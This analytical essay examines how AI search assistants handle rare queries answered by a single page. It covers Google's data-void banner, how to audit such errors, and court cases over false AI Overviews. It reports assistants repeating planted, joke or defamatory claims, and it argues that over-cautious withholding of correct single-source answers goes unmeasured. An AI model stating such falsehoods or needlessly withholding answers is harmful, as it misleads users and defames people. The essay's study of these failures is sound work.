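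The researchers found that the banner had stopped appearing in August 2024, and suggest that Google may have discontinued it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the websites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole study, and many queries that had once triggered the banner still returned poor sites.

While the banner existed, it appeared inconsistently. Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries about every four hours and found that, on average, 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next search. No rule based on which pages appeared, or in what order, could explain the changes.

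One estimate of how many data voids the banner missed comes from a model trained to predict the banner from the query and the search results. The model classed between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as had carried the banner. A simple cutoff based on the average quality of the sites gave a similar range, from 0.63% to 0.83%. These shares apply to queries promoted on social media, which probably attract more conspiracy theories than ordinary searches do. Like other ratings of whole sites, the cutoff would miss a joke on a respectable site.

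Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their data-void warnings on to the assistants that use those engines, but note that little is known about whether this happens. Passing them on would give a model information it cannot easily get from one page, such as how few other results there were. But Google's low-quality warnings, if passed on, would have reached the assistant for only a small fraction of the queries that needed them, and for none after August 2024.

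### Planted pages and accidental ones

Most of this evidence concerns pages written to fool a reader or a machine. The glue and rock answers of 2024 came from a forum joke and a satirical article that nobody had written for an assistant to find. An unreliable page can also contain an honest mistake, or advice that was correct until the product changed.

| Lone page | Possible warning sign | Main evidence about assistants |
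|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | Names and studies that appear nowhere else | Controlled experiments |
| Joke or satire | Replies, exaggeration, the publisher's reputation | Individual cases, such as the advice to eat rocks |
| Outdated post | Its date, or the version of a product it describes | Scattered examples |
| Honest mistake | Often none | Little direct measurement |

Planted pages are much easier to study than accidental ones. Researchers know that the planted claim is false and how many pages they published, and they can look for an invented name or statistic in the answer. To measure the effect of accidental pages, they would have to find real questions that only one page answers and establish the right answer without relying on that page. For a question about an obscure boiler valve, this might mean examining the boiler itself. News reports don't fill the gap, because people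 share screenshots of absurd answers, such as advice to eat rocks, but are unlikely to notice or share a slightly wrong valve setting.

Other tests come close to the accidental case but don't match it. The RAGuard dataset uses real Reddit discussions, but they concern famous politicians whose claims PolitiFact had already checked. The *Synthetic Web* experiments used a single misleading article, but it was written for the test and placed among many true ones.

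Results for planted pages may overestimate or underestimate those for accidental ones. A planted page answers the expected question directly and in a serious tone, while a forum joke may match the question poorly and have replies from people laughing at it. But many accidental pages are on large, old sites that are highly visible in search engines. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, pages on high-visibility sites appeared in 56% of responses, nearly twice the rate for pages on medium-visibility sites.

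Tests that use only planted false pages cannot detect excessive caution. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 rare questions, each answered by a single page. Fifty of the pages are planted and false, and the other 950 are honest pages that are right 80% of the time. The 1,000 pages give 760 right answers and 240 wrong ones, of which only 50 come from planted pages. An assistant that ignored every single-source answer would get a perfect score on a test of planted pages, but it would withhold all 760 right answers. A fairer test would mix false single-source pages with true ones on equally obscure subjects.

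Other sources may also come to repeat an accidental page. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The report was plagiarized from a satirical paper written for April Fools' Day in 2015. The journal retracted the report, and its author admitted that it was fake. No assistant was involved, but until the retraction, a search for the syndrome could have returned both the joke and an apparently serious medical article that supported it.

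Outdated posts are hard to detect because they were sincere and may have been right when written, so neither a sarcasm detector nor checking the writer's track record would reveal the problem. The date is the main clue, but a search tool may report only when the page was last updated.

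## Oversight of assistants on rare queries

Developers' testers, outside auditors, regulators and courts can correct only the errors they notice. Errors on rare queries are easy to miss because few people ask each one and there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

### Why an overall error rate hides the problem

Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's queries fall into data voids and it answers 30% of those queries wrongly. These errors add 0.15 percentage points to its overall error rate (0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0015). A random sample of 1,000 queries would contain, on average, five void queries and 1.5 of these errors. The sample would have a 22% chance of containing none of the errors. Yet at a billion queries a day, the assistant would give 1.5 million of these wrong answers.

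An overall score can't show a change this small. In Oumi's February 2026 test of AI Overviews, 9% of the answers to 4,326 searches were wrong, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. The error rate in data voids could therefore double without visibly affecting the result. Benchmarks probably also contain fewer data voids than real traffic does, because their writers need questions with well-established answers.

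A separate sample of 300 void queries would measure the error rate much better. At 95% confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) = 0.052

or about 5 points. To find 300 void queries by random sampling, testers would have to look through about 60,000. A filter could reduce the work by picking out queries with few results or poor ones. If it caught 80% of void queries and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, people would need to review only about 1,050 flagged queries to find 300 real ones. However, the assistant might do better or worse on the void queries that the filter missed.

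The 300 queries should also cover 300 different subjects, because an assistant's answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Writing ten wordings of each of 30 questions would be easier, but if the errors within each set have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of sources reduces each set of ten answers to 1.8 independent ones. That leaves about 55 independent answers in all, and the margin of error grows to 12 points.

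### What raters and graders can check

Someone still has to decide which of the 300 answers are wrong. Google pays outside raters to assess its search results. In its public guidelines, it tells them to look for independent information about a website's reputation, but not to hold it against a small site if they find none. This is fair to small sites, but on a rare query the rater may have no more evidence than the assistant had.

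A rater who searches for confirmation of an answer may find only the page that the assistant used. Suppose 90 of the 300 answers are wrong, and independent evidence exists for only a fifth of the questions. For the other questions, the raters find the assistant's page, see that it agrees with the answer and mark the answer correct. They catch 18 of the 90 errors and report an error rate of 6%, with a margin of about 3 points, when the true rate is 30%. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would find the same pages.

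A third verdict, "could not verify", would prevent this mistake but make the result much vaguer. The raters would report 18 wrong answers, 42 right ones and 240 unresolved, so the true error rate could be from 6% to 86%. Narrowing that range would require evidence from outside the web. A tester might have to telephone the village shop about its opening hours or examine the boiler.

Human checkers did well in *Synthetic Web*, where there were true articles to find, but the four researchers in Ge and colleagues' test were right only about half the time when the evidence conflicted.

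Model graders are cheaper than human raters, but they depend on the same web pages as the assistant and may share its mistakes. The models that rated news sites for Yang and Menczer seemed to share one another's mistakes. A separate checking step can still catch some errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models relied on false documents when writing reports, although they had rejected those documents when asked to check them. But those models could search for other evidence, and there was enough of it for all five checkers to reject every document used in the tests.

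A citation check tests whether the linked page supports the sentence next to it. A 2026 court case includes one error such a check would catch and another it could miss. In January, people searched for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview described the firm as known for dubious business practices. LG München I (2026), the regional court, found that the first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company and did not mention the publisher, an error that anyone who compared the overview with that page would have noticed.

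Google also pointed to customers' complaints on review sites about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. A sentence based closely on those complaints could pass a citation check, but the court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough to show that the accusations were true. A checker who wants to know whether a claim is true therefore has to do more than confirm that it matches the cited source.

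### Measures that could make errors visible

Dedicated test sets are the most direct remedy for the sampling problem, but their questions don't stay rare for long. Once testers publish a question about an obscure subject, other people write about it and the data void starts to fill, as probably happened with Germain's hot-dog ranking. Testers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't judge whether the test was fair, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard's audits. Publishing each set after its last use would be a reasonable compromise, though it would still require a steady supply of new questions with verified answers.

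An investigator could reconstruct an error from a record of the assistant's rewritten searches, the pages as they stood at the time, the passages given to the model and the final answer. Without such a record, even the wording of an answer can be hard to establish. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court that ruled on a trademark dispute over AI summaries, noted that nobody can reliably reproduce an answer because the system writes a new text for every query. In the Munich case, Google did not concede that the disputed overviews had appeared, and the publisher had to rely on copies attached to emails.

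The main objection to keeping such records is privacy. Search histories can reveal illnesses, debts and family disputes, and removing the user's name protects people least on rare queries. If only one person is likely to ask about a certain accident in a small village, the query identifies that person. Developers could keep records for a short time and let only auditors see them, but a complaint might then arrive after the record has been deleted.

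If an assistant showed the number of independent sources, users could see when ten links lead back to one forum post. But methods for detecting copies often fail when a language model has rewritten the text, and a label reading "three independent sources" would be worse than no label if all three pages were rewrites of the same post. The count also doesn't measure quality, since one manufacturer's manual can be better evidence than three independent guesses. A more cautious assistant would show a label only when it had found a common origin, and would never certify that sources were independent.

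Companies could also publish how often their assistants flag weak claims. Outsiders can currently measure this only in special cases, such as Guerra and colleagues' experiment with planted pages, where 27% of the responses that used a page included a warning. But a company could improve its published rate by warning about everything. If an assistant flags 90% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones, a warning multiplies the odds of an error by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. The company would need to publish both figures, and it could calculate them only if it knew which answers were wrong.

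### Correction channels and approved sites

A correction channel relies on people who already know the right answer, usually because the false claim is about them. In the Munich case, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also sent the complaint by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews explicitly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company that earlier ones had linked it to.

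This correction channel was slow, but it at least had a motivated user. A person who reads the wrong direction for a boiler valve may never discover the mistake, and no one else is likely to pursue a correction. People can also abuse correction channels. A manufacturer could report a true account of a fault as false, and if the account is a single forum post, its author may never learn that the assistant has stopped using it. Telling the author about the complaint would help, but an old pseudonymous account may have no working address.

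Limiting answers on rare queries to approved sites would remove most jokes and planted pages, but the drawbacks would be greater for assistants that use other sites more. *User First Intelligence* examined one vendor's index of AI answers about large US companies in October 2026. Video and community sites made up a median 21% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with 0.6% to 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini assistant. For answers about education in thirteen countries, the shares were 14.0% in Google's search features and 0.6% in the others. A ban on such sites would therefore change Google's search answers far more than the other assistants' answers. These queries were not especially rare, and the share may well be higher where institutions have published nothing.

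The main objection is that the rule would exclude witnesses whom no institution has recorded. The first person to describe a brake fault may be a driver, and the first to notice a side effect may be a patient writing under a pseudonym. After a local flood, the only report of a closed road may come from someone who lives on it. An approved site may report these things eventually, but people need the information sooner. The rule also would not guarantee accuracy, because a respectable site can republish satire, as the geological software company did.

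A narrower rule seems easier to defend. An assistant could require an approved source only for instructions that might injure someone, such as a drug dose or a gas valve setting. For other questions, it could give a single witness's account with a specific warning. This follows from the answering threshold, which rises with the harm a mistake could cause. Developers would still have to decide which questions are dangerous, including some that look harmless.

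### The Munich and Berlin rulings

On 28 May 2026 LG München I ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the disputed claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant without a full trial. Google said that it would appeal and that the vast majority of overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

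Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list, requiring them to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because it considered the overview Google's own statement.

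The court gave several reasons. The overview began by answering "yes", organized the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Above all, it linked the publisher to other companies when none of the cited pages did. The court added that people can use the internet without AI summaries but could hardly use it without ordinary search results.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know they should check what an AI writes. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared users of overviews to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

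The ruling would also affect how companies handle complaints. The court was willing to consider that the duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but it would not limit that duty to obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors, and it had not done so even after the publisher complained. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this point may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is.

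Such a comparison would catch a claim that appears in none of the sources, but not a false page that the assistant summarized correctly. The court's treatment of evidence is more relevant to a single unreliable page. Several of the factual accusations were so damaging that Google had to show they were probably true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. A company that repeats a lone pseudonymous accusation could be in the same position. The publisher had to provide the evidence on a less damaging claim, that it worked with a particular debt collector, and it lost on that point.

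Google's liability is less certain if an overview faithfully summarizes one false page. The court held Google liable mainly because the overview contained claims its sources did not. But it also held that Google had adopted the reviewers' complaints by turning them into statements of its own, and that reasoning could extend to an accurate summary.

Replacing the overview did not end the case, because the system might produce the old claims again. The court wanted a binding promise from Google, backed by a penalty, and Google had not given one. That requirement makes sense for an assistant that writes a new answer each time, since one good answer to a complainant's query is weak evidence that the next will be good.

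Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II rejected a claim by a perfume company. Users had asked for cheaper scents that resemble well-known perfumes, and the AI summaries had named the original brands. The court held that the search operator had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content and had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication.

Grünecker contrasts the two rulings and regards the Berlin approach as closer to how AI search works in practice. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and nobody asked the court to decide who is responsible for a false accusation. The perfume company had also made clear that its case did not depend on whether the operator had ignored a complaint.

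### Defamation suits in the United States

American courts have not yet settled whether a company is liable for a false AI search summary. The closest case is probably that of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The attorney general had never sued the firm. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

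The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, considers the case much stronger because the firm has economic losses. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. That ruling addressed only which court should hear the case.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Google over 22 statements that he says its chatbots made between August and October 2025, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. In July 2026 Adams, a judge in Delaware, refused to dismiss the suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). She did not find Google liable. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could possibly win.

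Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This is hard to prove for a rare query, because nobody at the company is likely to have seen the false claim before someone complains. Starbuck says he complained publicly in December 2023, and that two months later a Google employee who had tried to help him wrote that she had failed and had resigned. He says he also wrote to Google twice in the two weeks before the first of the 22 statements, and that its legal department received both letters. Adams held that these warnings could support a finding of malice, although the contents of the letters are not yet before the court.

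Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objects that he cannot call the system unreliable and then rely on its number. Adams let the allegation stand because it might be true, and left the matter until the parties exchange evidence. A log of the system's answers could settle how many people received the statements.

Adams also postponed the question of whether disclaimers protect Google. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its accuracy. That court had evidence of what the user saw and when, which Adams lacked. Users can't tell from a general disclaimer, or from a caveat on every answer, which answers are less reliable.

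Another open question is how far Section 230 applies. This 1996 federal law protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why it offers no protection for text that an AI generates. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so Adams did not rule on it. The law might help a company more if its assistant quoted a forum post word for word, because someone else would then have made the false statement.

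Even a strict rule on defamation would cover only a small part of the problem, because it protects identifiable people and companies from false statements about them. Wrong advice about a boiler valve, for example, can injure the reader without defaming anyone.

### Regulators and incident reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services, including Google Search, to assess systemic risks from their design and algorithms at least once a year, such as risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits. A pattern of false medical answers could fall under these duties, but scattered errors about appliances probably would not, even if there were many.

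Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers access to a service's internal data to study systemic risks. This could solve part of the sampling problem, because researchers could ask for queries with very few results instead of guessing what people search for. They would still have to show that the request concerned a systemic risk and that they could protect users' privacy. The DSA also limits liability for hosting other people's content, but LG München I held that this protection does not cover statements that Google's own AI composes.

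In October 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to set rules for Google's conduct. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed that publishers be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews and that Google properly attribute the content it uses. Better attribution would help people trace claims to their sources, but these measures are meant to ensure fair competition and do not test whether answers are true. Opt-outs could worsen some data voids if careful publishers withdraw their pages while people who want an assistant to repeat their claims leave theirs available.

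Laws on reporting serious AI incidents mostly concern much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include dangerous losses of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. An assistant that repeats a bad web page would fall outside the definition because the harm would be too small and the information is already public.

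The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. A wrong answer about a gas valve could qualify if it led to an injury. But someone would first have to connect the injury to the answer, which could be very hard without a record of what the assistant retrieved and wrote.
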